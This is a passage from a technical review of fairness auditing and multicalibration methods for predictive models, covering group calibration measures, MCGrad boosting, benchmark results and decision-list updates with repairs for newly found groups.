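where σ₀ is the noise level for the whole population. They tested the measure on a model that predicts which California households own a tablet computer. To create groups, they chose a feature at random, split the households at its median, kept one half at random and repeated the process until the group was too small to split. They kept every group along the way, up to 1,000 in total.

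| Measure | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiper statistic, whole population | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| M, the worst group allowing for noise | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Worst group without allowing for noise | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Recalibrating the scores for the population as a whole reduced its miscalibration to the level expected from chance alone. The last row got worse even though the model had improved, because a maximum that isn't adjusted for noise selects the smallest groups, where even perfectly calibrated scores would give values of about 0.2.

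The remaining M of 0.017 is about six times the noise level. By a rough calculation, with 1,000 groups and perfect calibration, the largest such ratio would exceed 4.4 in at most one audit in twenty. Some group is therefore very probably miscalibrated, even though the population as a whole is not. A smaller test on one county gave a ratio of 4.5, barely above that threshold. Its worst group looks more like a chance pattern than a real cause, since it was defined by language, the sexes of the householders, whether the survey's staff had filled in an answer about owning a telephone, and two sets of survey weights.

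M gives less weight to errors in small groups. For a group with 1% of the population and a typical spread of scores, σ₀/σₖ is about 0.1, so a Kuiper statistic of 0.3 counts as only 0.03. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that M mostly reflects the whole population until the model is well calibrated on that population. An auditor should therefore report each group's own error alongside M.

### False alarms

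An auditor who tests 1,000 well-served groups at the usual 5% significance level can expect about 50 false alarms. A learning algorithm that searches a large class of groups runs the same risk, even if it reports only one group, because it has in effect compared that group with all the others.

The simplest protection is to search for a group in one part of the data and test the result in another. Because the test covers only that group, its margin of error can be narrower. However, splitting the data leaves fewer people in each part.

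Some search methods include a significance test. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a technique that psychologists use to check whether a psychological test works the same way for different people. One version uses a permutation test, which compares the observed pattern with those produced by randomly shuffling the data. Unlike earlier tools such as SliceFinder, *FairTree* can split groups by age or income without first dividing these into bands. It also separates systematic bias from variance, which require different fixes. A developer can raise scores that are consistently too low, but needs better information to correct scores that are too high for some members of a group and too low for others.

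### Groups without demographic labels

All these searches need features that can describe the group. When demographic labels are missing, an auditor can look for groups of cases that the model processes similarly. For example, Lavi and colleagues record which branches of a set of decision trees a case passes through, or the activity in the last layers of a neural network. They then cluster cases with similar records and adjust the scores in each cluster separately. To avoid overfitting, they keep each cluster's adjustment close to the one for the whole population.

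On six tabular datasets and several image and text datasets, this method did as well as or better than strong methods that make one adjustment for everyone, measured by log loss and Brier score. The gains were most consistent on tabular data. But the method does not guarantee good results for any particular group, and Lavi and colleagues present it as a complement to multicalibration. Each cluster contains cases that the model treats alike, so a group can be scattered across many clusters if the model has no information that distinguishes its members from other people.

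People who know the setting can suggest groups that neither a list of protected attributes nor a clustering algorithm would produce. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Demographic groups appeared in 90% of the studies and clinical groups in only 14%. None covered disability or patients with limited English. The paper quotes an engineer from an earlier study, who said that developers learn about such problems "if someone raises hell online".

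Mahamadou and colleagues then interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford Health Care and identified eleven groups that might be at risk. The first tool flags blood tests that are unlikely to show a change. Clinicians worried about patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate, and about patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed, who need several more days of monitoring even if their results look stable. The second tool looks for a rare heart condition in electrocardiograms, and a developer pointed out that patterns that suggest the condition in other patients can be normal in young black athletes. The third tool predicts hospital readmission, and a clinician and a patient group raised the problem of patients who cannot read their discharge instructions in English.

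For most of these groups, poor performance is a hypothesis, since the interviews did not measure how well the tools worked for them. The interviews also covered only a single health system. Mahamadou and colleagues conclude that purely data-driven methods would miss important sources of disparity. This is more convincing for some groups than for others. Hospital records show who is on dialysis, so a search that includes clinical features could find those patients if the tool makes more mistakes about them. Limited English and unstable housing are often not recorded reliably, and a search cannot find a group defined by information missing from the data. In those cases, a hospital can use interviews to learn what it needs to start recording.

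### When a search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that one method, with one dataset and one class of groups, did not find a problem. When the defer search on census data stopped, its models were on average 1.8 percentage points less accurate, across groups and states, than models that Globus-Harris and colleagues had built by going through eleven demographic groups in turn. The simpler approach did better on six of the eleven groups. The search had missed possible improvements even for groups as familiar as men and white people.

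Commercial optimisation software doesn't remove this doubt. Hsu and colleagues warn that these programs gain speed through rounding and shortcuts that can make them miss a solution. If an auditor searches for a group whose disparity exceeds a limit and the program returns "no solution", that result doesn't prove that the model is fair.

In some narrower cases, an audit that finds no disparity can prove that the model is fair to the groups considered. If the list of groups is short, an auditor can check every one. For groups defined by linear rules that split the population in half, Hsu and colleagues point to methods that test whether the data have the properties their algorithm relies on. If the data pass and the audit finds nothing, the model is fair to every group in that class, up to the chosen tolerance. For other classes, an auditor can at least plant a known disparity in a copy of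 the data and check whether the search detects it.

In general, no search can show that a model is Bayes-optimal, because it would have to rule out every possible group and every possible rival model. But Globus-Harris and colleagues argue that if a group's error rate stays high and many capable searchers cannot find a better model for it, the data are the likely cause, and the developer should collect more records or better features for the group's members.

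## Correcting predictions for many groups at once

When an audit finds that a model's scores are inaccurate for a group, the developer can correct them. This may make scores less accurate for other groups, because one applicant can belong to several, such as renters, self-employed people and people under thirty. Methods for multicalibration, the guarantee that scores match outcome rates within every group, therefore make many corrections in sequence. Most are post-processing methods, which adjust a trained model's scores without retraining it.

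### Patching one group and score range at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues published the first such algorithm along with the definition of multicalibration. It can start from an existing model or from a score of 0.5 for everyone. The developer chooses the groups, a tolerance and a bin width, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort people into bins by their current score, for example 0.3 to 0.4.
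2. Take each combination of a group and a bin, such as renters scored between 0.3 and 0.4. Call this a cell, and skip it if it contains too few people to measure.
3. Compare the average score in the cell with the share of its members who have the outcome.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in the cell. Set any score that falls below 0 to 0 and any that rises above 1 to 1.
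5. Repeat until a full pass finds no cell outside the tolerance, then give everyone in a bin that bin's average score.

Suppose a cell contains 5% of all applicants, each scored 0.30, and 40% of them repay. The algorithm raises their scores to 0.40. With a score of 0.30, the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 for those who repay and 0.3² = 0.09 for those who default, an average of 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.25. With a score of 0.40, the average is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. The mean squared error in the cell falls by 0.01, so the mean squared error across all applicants falls by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

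A patch can also make accurate scores wrong. Suppose 100 renters are scored 0.30 and 40 of them repay, including nine of the 30 renters under age thirty. The younger renters' scores were right, so raising all 100 scores to 0.40 makes theirs ten points too high. If no other young applicant has a score near 0.40, the algorithm finds this cell on its next pass and lowers those 30 scores back to 0.30. The other 70 renters keep a score of 0.40, and 31 of them (44%) repay. That difference is within a tolerance of 0.05, so the algorithm can stop.

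### Why the patching ends

The algorithm cannot go round in circles, because every patch lowers the mean squared error. Let s be the scores in a cell, y the outcomes and δ the average of y − s. Adding δ to every score changes the average squared error in the cell by

E[(y − s)²] − E[(y − s − δ)²] = 2δE[y − s] − δ² = δ².

If the cell holds a share w of the population, overall error falls by wδ². Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 may reduce the error further and never increases it. In the renters example, the first patch lowers the total squared error by 100 × 0.1² = 1 and the second by 30 × 0.1² = 0.3, even though the second partly undoes the first.

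A model that scores everyone 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25, and squared error cannot fall below zero. If every patch lowers the error by at least 0.0005, there can be at most 0.25 / 0.0005 = 500 patches.

The general bound on the number of patches depends on the smallest cell that the algorithm will patch. With a tolerance of α, bins of width λ and groups that each hold at least a share γ of the population, the algorithm skips any cell with less than a share αλ of its group. Ignoring sampling error, each patch lowers the mean squared error by at least α² × αλγ. If α and λ are both 0.1 and γ is 0.05, each patch lowers the error by at least 0.000005, so there can be at most 50,000 patches. The bound does not depend on the number of groups, so covering 59,049 groups instead of eleven makes each pass slower but does not raise the maximum number of patches.

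This argument does not apply to constrained training, because its model class is fixed. By contrast, each patch adds a rule to the model, such as "if the applicant rents and the current score is between 0.3 and 0.4, add 0.10", so the corrected model usually falls outside the developer's original class. However, a lower squared error does not necessarily change any decision. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 refuses the applicants in the first example whether they score 0.30 or 0.40.

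### Reusing the same records

The proof assumes that the algorithm can use each cell's true outcome rate, but in practice it must estimate these rates from a sample. Each patch affects which cells the algorithm checks next, so reusing the sample risks overfitting in the same way as reusing a holdout set. Drawing new records for every patch would solve this but would require much more data.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead place a procedure between the algorithm and the data. The algorithm submits a cell's current average score, and the procedure either confirms that it is close enough or returns an outcome rate with random noise added. The noise provides differential privacy, so no single record has much influence on the answers. This also reduces overfitting, which requires the answers to depend closely on the particular records sampled. The number of records needed grows only with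 the logarithm of the number of groups, but also with 1/α^5.5, so halving the tolerance α takes about 45 times as many records.

### Boosting with the score as an input

The original algorithm needs a list of groups, and its running time grows with the length of that list. Meta's MCGrad needs only a list of protected features, such as age and country. It is based on gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

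MCGrad adds the base model's score to the inputs of these trees. A branch can then isolate a cell, such as people who rent, are under thirty and have a score below 0.35. If the scores in that cell are too low, raising them reduces the training loss, so ordinary boosting software will find the cell without anyone specifying it.

MCGrad needs more than one round because the corrected scores define new cells. Each new round takes the previous round's scores as an input and fits another set of trees. After each round, the scores are right on average in the cells defined by the previous round's scores. Once a round barely changes the scores, the old and new cells are nearly the same, so the model is close to multicalibrated on its training data. Tax and colleagues found that stopping after a single round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of their 11 test datasets. On four of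 the census datasets, the best number of rounds was between 20 and 35.

More rounds also make overfitting more likely. MCGrad sets aside validation data and stops at the last round before the log loss on those data rises. It then refits the model on all the data with that number of rounds. If the first round raises the validation loss, MCGrad returns the base model unchanged.

A second safeguard deals with extreme scores. Among people with very low scores, a small sample may contain no positive outcomes, and a tree could lower their scores almost to zero. To prevent this, MCGrad adds up f(x)(1 − f(x)) over the people in each final branch and requires a total of at least 20. If everyone in the branch has a score of 0.01, the branch must contain about 2,000 people. Tax and colleagues found that engineers would not adopt a method that needed tuning for each model, so they chose this and the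 other default settings using 35 of Meta's internal datasets.

### Benchmark results

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets of 11,079 to 3.2 million cases each. They compared it with isotonic regression, the original algorithm, and a 2025 method by Jin and colleagues that fits one round of two-level trees. Isotonic regression ignores groups and converts scores into outcome rates with a single step function that never decreases. They scored each method by the worst group's calibration error divided by its noise level, a measure proposed by Guy and colleagues.

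| Method | What the developer supplies | Average fall in error, unspecified groups | Average fall in error, prespecified groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | Features | 56.1% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues | Groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Original algorithm | Groups | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | Neither | 9.6% | 16% |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets when tested on the unspecified groups, a large collection of combinations of features. On the prespecified groups, which were short lists of fewer than 15, it was best on only five datasets. The first comparison gives MCGrad an advantage, because the two methods that require groups received only the short lists and were then tested on groups outside them. On the listed groups, MCGrad's average lead over Jin and colleagues' method was only three percentage points, which is still a good result for a method that received the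 features but not the group definitions.

MCGrad was also much faster with many groups. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 1,300 for Jin and colleagues' method and 5,000 for the original algorithm.

The choice of base model makes the gains harder to interpret. Every method started from logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and, unlike boosted trees, cannot learn on its own that debt matters differently for salaried and self-employed applicants. MCGrad lowered log loss by 10.4% on average, but some of that gain probably comes from adding a more flexible model, which a developer could have used from the start. Starting the comparison from well-tuned boosted trees would show how much feeding back the scores adds.

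### Results at Meta

Tax and colleagues' production tests partly fill this gap. On Looper, a Meta platform that trains and compares models automatically, they tested MCGrad on 27 models that were already boosted trees. The existing versions used Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve to convert scores into probabilities. In live comparisons, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of the 27 models, and Meta adopted the MCGrad versions of those 24.

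The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the highest scores pick out positive cases, rose for 24 models and did not change for the others. Platt scaling keeps people in the same order, so it cannot affect this measure. MCGrad must therefore have improved the ranking by using information the original trees had not captured. In one model the area rose from 0.18 to 0.24, though the Brier score barely changed.

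On a second platform, adding MCGrad reduced log loss for 88.7% of 120 models, with a median change of -1.4%. It reduced expected calibration error for 86% of them, with a median change of -54%. These models had no earlier calibration step, so Platt scaling or isotonic regression might have produced part of the improvement.

MCGrad made some models worse. In the worst tenth of models, log loss rose by at least 0.02% and expected calibration error by at least 7.6%. In a later test on 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3% of them, but in the worst tenth log loss rose by at least 1.75% and calibration error rose by at least 26%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures in the first test and mostly found mistakes by the engineers, such as training and test data from different populations. Early stopping cannot prevent such failures, because it relies on validation data that resemble the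 cases the model will be used on.

These production figures show that the method can improve large commercial systems, but they are measured over each model's whole population, so they do not show whether the worst-served groups gained.

### Does a good model need correcting?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, questioned whether developers need these methods. They tested the original multicalibration algorithm and a newer family of algorithms that treat the problem as a game between two players. They did more than 40,000 runs on five tabular datasets and about 1,700 on image and text data. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 groups, each with at least 0.5% of the cases.

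On tabular data, post-processing usually did little to improve calibration within groups if a model was already well calibrated overall. The table shows the worst group's calibration error on MEPS, a dataset about medical visits, with each model's accuracy in brackets.

| Base model | No correction | Original algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
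| Random forest | 0.083 (86.3%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.084 (86.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 (86.6%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.097 (86.3%) |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |

Correction improved only naive Bayes, a simple method whose scores tend to be too extreme, and isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement. The original algorithm's results are identical in every row, which suggests that the settings with the best group calibration used all the data for correction and none to train the base model. About 17% of cases have the outcome, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right 83% of the time, almost as often as the corrected models.

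The uncorrected models may still have performed poorly for some groups. An error of 0.086 means that scores in the worst group were off by almost nine percentage points on average. Some of that error is noise, because the smallest groups contained few people. The results show only that the available algorithms could not reliably reduce the error.

Post-processing worked better on HMDA, a dataset of mortgage applications, where it lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It also worked better on image and text data, where the original algorithm reduced that error in five of six experiments. For a model that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. But for a model that detects toxic comments, the original algorithm reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032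 without any information about the groups. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying standard methods like isotonic regression first, since they are quick and need no tuning. The multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and a full search for good settings took one to two hours for each tabular model.

### The cost of holding data back

Post-processing needs records that the base model did not train on, because a neural network may fit its training data so closely that no errors are left there to correct. When Hansen and colleagues reused the training data anyway, it did not help in most cases, and on a credit dataset it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.10 compared with using separate data.

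But records kept for correction can't be used for training. For the neural network on the mortgage data, holding back 40% of the training records gave the best group calibration. Accuracy was highest with 10% held back, and about two percentage points lower with 40%.

Holding back data for correction hurts small groups most. In a dataset of 10,000 records, a group that makes up 0.25% has 25 members, and holding back a quarter of them leaves about 19 for training and six for correction. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) tested post-processing with up to 81 groups, as many as 55 of them below that size, on census data from ten US states over four years. They combined it with Mixup, which makes more use of the remaining records by training a model on blends of pairs of them. The combination improved a joint measure of accuracy and multicalibration by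 up to 14%. Fair Mixup, a version that blends minority with majority records and penalises differences between them, made results worse in nearly every experiment. In the chest X-ray experiments described earlier, too, a method designed around the protected groups did worse than one that ignored them.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

Tax and colleagues say their findings contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, because isotonic regression was not competitive in their tests and MCGrad improved both accuracy and multicalibration. But the two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. On MEPS, which both teams used, Tax and colleagues also found little evidence of miscalibration, and MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8%. The largest reduction, 93%, came on a dataset with 3.2 million cases, while Hansen and colleagues' largest tabular dataset had 200,000.

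The two studies also measure error differently. Tax and colleagues divide each error by its noise level, so the same error counts ten times as much in a group of a million as in a group of 10,000. This measure can therefore fall a lot on a very large dataset even when no one's score changes much. Hansen and colleagues measure the error itself, on short lists of groups.

Together, the studies suggest that a developer with ten or twenty thousand tabular records and a well-calibrated model will gain little from multicalibration, and may lose accuracy by holding data back from training. With millions of records, or with groups that nobody has listed, a boosting method with early stopping is worth trying.

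### Can ordinary training produce multicalibration?

A theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation for why good models need so little correction. It covers every group that a neural network with k nodes can pick out. For almost every size n, any n-node network whose squared loss is close to the lowest possible at that size is approximately multicalibrated on all these groups.

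The proof uses the same patches as the original algorithm. Suppose an n-node network has scores that are wrong for some group that a k-node network can identify. Adding a patch for that group lowers the loss, and the patched model is a network with about n + k nodes. So if the original network had the lowest loss for its size, about k extra nodes must be able to lower the loss noticeably. This cannot happen at many sizes, because the lowest achievable loss starts at no more than 1, never rises as networks grow, and cannot fall below zero.

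If a network with k nodes can identify the groups, the multicalibration error of a loss-minimising network exceeds √α at no more than (k + 2)/α network sizes. When k is 98, up to 10,000 sizes can have an error above 0.1, and up to a million can have an error above 0.01. A penalty on network size can avoid these exceptions altogether.

Because this error is weighted by group size, the guarantee is looser for small groups. The theorem also assumes that training finds nearly the best network of its size and that the loss is measured on the whole population, not a sample. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training alone ensures fairness. The result also does not extend to simple model classes. The logistic regression with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated overall, which is another reason to be careful with benchmarks that start from a logistic regression.

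Flexible models can also be accurate overall and still biased for some groups. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) compared a random forest with a linear model on simulated data with two binary attributes, labelled sex and ethnicity. The random forest often had the lower squared error but could have larger average errors within groups. Ordinary least squares makes a linear model's average error in a group exactly zero on the training data if the inputs include an indicator for that group. When Ye and Li removed the indicators, the linear model's group errors grew. Developers should therefore measure group errors directly, even for a very accurate model.

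### What the 2026 work on boosting adds

When Tax and colleagues introduced MCGrad, they showed that its error is small if successive rounds change the scores very little, but they did not prove that the changes shrink. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), including several of MCGrad's developers, proved this in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*. Under their conditions, the smallest change in the first T rounds and the multicalibration error on the training data at that round are both at most proportional to 1/√T, so running four times as many rounds halves the bound.

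After some point, further rounds make predictions worse on new data. For log loss, the paper's bound on the error in the whole population is lowest when the number of rounds grows in proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data justifies twice as many rounds. Even then, halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data. The bound also requires trees whose output changes smoothly with the score, whereas the output of ordinary trees jumps at each cut-off.

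In their experiments, training error kept falling over 20 rounds on all five datasets, but error on held-out data soon began to rise. Held-out error was lowest within the first two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and at around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. It then rose by up to a third on the smaller datasets. Haimovich and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the number of rounds by validation, as MCGrad already does.

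The original algorithm sorts scores into bins in every round, so a poorly chosen bin width affects every later correction. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) analyse a method similar to MCGrad that leaves scores unrounded during boosting and rounds them once at the end. A developer can therefore compare several bin widths without retraining.

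They also prove that this last rounding is necessary in general. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and a model gives a score of 0.5001 to those who will repay and 0.4999 to the others. Everyone scored 0.5001 repays, so the calibration error at that score is almost 0.5, even though both scores are close to the overall repayment rate. Rounding both scores to 0.50 puts all applicants in one group, half of whom repay, so the error disappears.

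The guarantee depends on which corrections the trees can make. Adjusting scores only by group gives multiaccuracy, while also being able to limit an adjustment to a range of scores gives multicalibration after rounding. Removing the bins does not reduce the amount of data required. Richer corrections need more data to learn, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon do not claim to improve on the usual requirement for boosting methods, which grows as about 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε. Other algorithms need only about 1/ε³, the best possible rate, but they treat the data as a sequence of cases chosen by an adversary.

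According to Ye and Li, boosting with squared error, if continued indefinitely, converges to the closest approximation to the true probabilities that a sum of its available corrections can produce. The resulting model is multicalibrated for everything such sums can express, which may be far more than the groups the developer had in mind. The choice of trees or other correction rules therefore partly determines which groups the guarantee covers. In their experiments, more boosting could also reduce calibration error while lowering overall accuracy on new data, so stopping early affects the balance between the two.

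### Confidence scores for language models

The same methods can correct the confidence scores of language models, where each case is a question and the outcome is whether the model's answer is correct. Suppose a model gives 400 answers with a confidence of 0.8, and 320 of them are correct. The score is calibrated overall, but the model might be right on 270 of 300 geography questions (90%) and only 50 of 100 questions about drug doses (50%). Detommaso and colleagues (2024) used multicalibration to score how likely an answer is to be a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Ye and Li explain that Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering questions and answers with similar numerical representations, or by having a language model label them, so nobody had to list the topics in advance. The standard algorithm overfitted, so they used early stopping and bins that adapt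 to the data. According to Hansen and colleagues, the study aimed to improve confidence scores overall and did not report results for protected groups. A hospital that wanted equally reliable scores for questions from patients with limited English would still have to test for that.

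## Adding a newly found group to a deployed model

The multicalibration methods above cover groups, or combinations of features, that the developer chose beforehand. Sometimes people discover only after deployment that a model serves a group badly. Retraining the model to include that group takes time and can increase errors for people the model already serves well. Globus-Harris and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and place one new rule in front of it.

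The rule comes from a certificate of suboptimality, the kind of pair (g, h) that the searches described earlier produce. The new model f′ uses h for members of g and the old model f for everyone else:

f′(x) = h(x) if g(x) = 1, and f′(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 0.

For example, if an analyst finds a separate model that predicts repayment better for seasonal workers, the lender checks whether each new applicant does seasonal work and, if so, uses the separate model.

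### Why the updates must come to an end

Every such update lowers the overall error. Let μ be the group's weight and let Δ = L(f, g) − L(h, g) be the gain on the group. The old and new models make the same predictions outside g, so they have the same average loss there, which we can call R. The overall losses are then

L(f) = μ L(f, g) + (1 − μ) R,

L(f′) = μ L(h, g) + (1 − μ) R.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L(f) − L(f′) = μΔ. If μ and Δ are only lower bounds on the group's weight and the gain, the overall loss falls by at least μΔ. The proof works for any loss between 0 and 1, however complicated g and h are.

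Suppose the developer accepts an update only if μΔ is at least ε. Each update then lowers the overall loss by at least ε, and the loss can't go below zero, so the number of updates is at most the starting loss divided by ε. This is no more than 1/ε, because the loss starts at 1 or less. A model that begins with an error rate of 30% can have at most 30 updates if ε is 0.01, however many groups people propose. In practice the developer has to estimate each gain from a holdout set, and the limit becomes 2/ε because an accepted update may lower the true loss by only ε/2.

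Each update enlarges the model class, as the multicalibration patches do, whereas constrained training keeps the class fixed. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a single update that predicts 1 − x for group B removes every error.

That update works only if the model can use group membership when it makes a prediction. As Deng and Hsu (2024) point out in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, privacy or legal concerns can make protected attributes unavailable at that stage.

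### When a later update harms an earlier group

The proof covers the whole population and the newest group, g, but not earlier groups that overlap with g, because h may be better on g overall and worse on the part g shares with an earlier group.

Suppose the original model f₀ is wrong 30% of the time in every part of the population. Group g₁ makes up 40% of the population, group g₂ makes up 30%, and 10% of the population belongs to both. The table shows how three changes affect the error rates.

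| Model | Only g₁ (weight 0.3) | Both (0.1) | Only g₂ (0.2) | Neither (0.4) | All of g₁ | All of g₂ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀, the original | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| f₁, after adding h₁ for g₁ | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 23.3% | 22% |
| f₂, after adding h₂ for g₂ | 10% | 40% | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20% |
| f₃, after the repair | 10% | 10% | 5% | 30% | 10% | 6.7% | 17% |

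The first update uses a model h₁ with a 10% error rate on g₁, both inside and outside the overlap. It lowers error by 20 points on 40% of the population, so overall error falls by eight points, to 22%.

The second model, h₂, errs on 5% of the people in g₂ but not g₁, and on 40% of the people in both groups. Its error across g₂ is (0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%) / 0.3 = 16.7%. This is lower than the current 23.3%, so the pair (g₂, h₂) is a valid certificate, and overall error falls to 20%. But the people in both groups now get h₂'s predictions, which raises the error on g₁ from 10% to 17.5%.

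A repair fixes this by comparing f₂ with the earlier model, f₁. On g₁, f₁ is wrong 10% of the time and f₂ is wrong 17.5% of the time, so (g₁, f₁) is a certificate against f₂. The developer applies the usual update, so that f₁ again makes the predictions for members of g₁. Their error returns to 10%, and overall error falls by 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 points, to 17%. In this case error on g₂ also falls, because h₂ did badly on people who belong to both groups.

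A repair can also harm another group on the list, which then needs its own repair. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore repeat the check after every change, comparing the current model with all earlier versions on every group added so far. This process must end because each repair is an ordinary update that lowers overall error, so repairs and new groups share the same limit of 2/ε.

Putting h₁ back for g₁ would have given the same result here. But if another update had already cut g₁'s error to 6%, going back to h₁ would bring its error down only to 10%, while a repair can return the group to the version that achieved 6%.

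### What the repairs promise

With high probability, the repaired model f_t satisfies the following for every group g added so far:

L(f_t, g) ≤ min L(f_ℓ, g) + ε/μ, where the minimum is over all earlier versions f_ℓ.

The developer compares a group's error with its best result so far, so small rises can't add up over many updates. But a group's error can still rise by up to ε/μ. With ε = 0.01, this allowance is 2.5 points for g₁, so the rise of 7.5 points triggers a repair. For a group with 4% of the population, the allowance would be 25 points. The same rise would add only 0.3 points to overall error, and the developer wouldn't repair it. The promise also doesn't protect groups that nobody has added yet.

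The final model in the example works as a list of steps:

1. If the person belongs to g₁, go to step 3.
2. If the person belongs to g₂, use h₂.
3. If the person belongs to g₁, use h₁.
4. Otherwise, use f₀.

Step 1 is the repair. It contains a pointer to the first step of f₁, which already forms the end of the list, because copying whole models would soon make the list very long. Globus-Harris and colleagues call this structure a pointer decision list. Its updates, including repairs, add at most 2/ε steps, or 200 if ε is 0.01. The system may have to check many group rules for each person, but it runs only one prediction model.

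Checking for repairs can take more work than making predictions. In theory, the developer may have to test up to 8/ε³ pairs of groups and earlier versions over the life of the model, or eight million if ε is 0.01. *Diversified Ensembling* (2024), which reports a later crowdsourcing experiment, describes a simpler method in which the developer records which earlier version performed best on each group and uses that version for the group again when the group's error rises.

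### Experiments with eleven census groups

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on US census data from 2018. The four tasks were to predict employment in New York (196,966 people), income in Oregon (21,918), health insurance coverage in Texas (98,927) and travel time in Florida (88,070). They defined eleven groups: six by race, two by sex and three by age.

The researchers started with a decision tree that had a single question. They then took the groups one at a time and trained a tree up to ten questions deep on each group's members, using 80% of the data. If the new tree lowered the group's error on the other 20%, they added it to the list and made any repairs that earlier groups needed.

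Once a group had joined the list, its error on that 20% never rose, and most groups continued to improve as others joined. The method used the same 20% to decide which updates to accept, which ensured that no listed group's error rose there but may make the figures too favourable for new cases. The gap between training error and error on the 20% tended to widen as the list grew. It was largest for small groups, though by the end it was almost always below ten points and often below five. Globus-Harris and colleagues deliberately started with a crude model to make the changes easy to see, and a better one would have left less room for improvement.

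Most groups also improved before they joined the list, but the Native group in Oregon, which combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, did not. Its error rose sharply when the groups for young and middle-aged people joined in rounds three and four, and no repair followed because the Native group had not yet joined. The developer could prevent this by running the repair checks for every group of interest from the start, even those without a model of their own. The proof would still hold, because any repair that passes the check lowers overall error. However, the protection would be weak because the group had 552 members, about 2.5% of the Oregon sample, so with ε = 0.01 its allowance would be 40 percentage points.

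Repairs were common, although Globus-Harris and colleagues do not give a count. In the New York employment task, repairs ensured that young people always got the predictions of the tree trained on young people. For the Native group, black people and people of "some other race", the last repairs pointed instead to the version of the list from after the group of older people was added, which was more accurate for all three groups than the trees trained only on their own members.

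The order in which groups joined also mattered. Globus-Harris and colleagues ran the New York task twice with different orders. In the first run, the checker accepted the trees for men and women but rejected those for Asian, white, multiracial and middle-aged people. In the second, it did the reverse. The final overall errors differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error for middle-aged people differed by 4.5 points and the error for black people by 6.5. Globus-Harris and colleagues describe the group errors as quite similar, but with about 24,000 black people in the data, 6.5 points is far more than sampling error would explain.

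A developer who has run both orders can combine the results. The final model that served Black people better provides a certificate for improving the other. Because Black people made up 12% of the New York data, using that certificate would lower the other model's overall error by 0.12 × 6.5, or about 0.8 points. The same applies to every other group for which the two models differ enough. A single pass through a list of groups can therefore stop well short of the best available model, so submitting the same groups again in another order is worthwhile.

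### Prepend, the same update for a fixed class

Tosh and Hsu independently developed the same update and called it Prepend, because each new rule goes at the front of the list. Prepend starts with a fixed class of groups G and a fixed class of rival models H. In each round, it searches all pairs (g, h) for the one whose gain most exceeds the allowance for that group, and adds that pair to the list. It stops when no gain exceeds its allowance.

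Prepend checks every group in every round, so it doesn't need a separate repair procedure. In the worked example, g₁ has an error of 17.5%, but h₁ would reduce it to 10%, so Prepend would put h₁ back at the front. However, Prepend guarantees only that each group will do about as well as it would with the best model in H. If a combination of several models has made a group do better than that, a later update can remove the advantage.

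Tosh and Hsu show that the right order cannot always be worked out once by a formula that uses only the sizes of the groups and each model's error on each group, such as putting the smallest groups first. They construct two populations in which all these numbers are the same, and prove that any list does at least 12.5 points worse than the best model for some group in one of the two. The right order depends on how the models perform where groups overlap. The worked example has the same problem, since h₂'s error of 16.7% across g₂ does not show that it is wrong about 40% of the overlap.

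Prepend's main weakness is how much data its guarantee requires. If every group makes up at least a share γ of the population, the number of training cases required grows with 1/(ε³γ²), where ε is now the excess error allowed in every group, whatever its size. The constants are also so large that, with an allowed excess error of ten percentage points and a smallest group of 10%, the theorem requires more than 20 billion cases. The census experiments show that such lists can help with far less data, so the theorem is more useful for comparing methods than for planning data collection.

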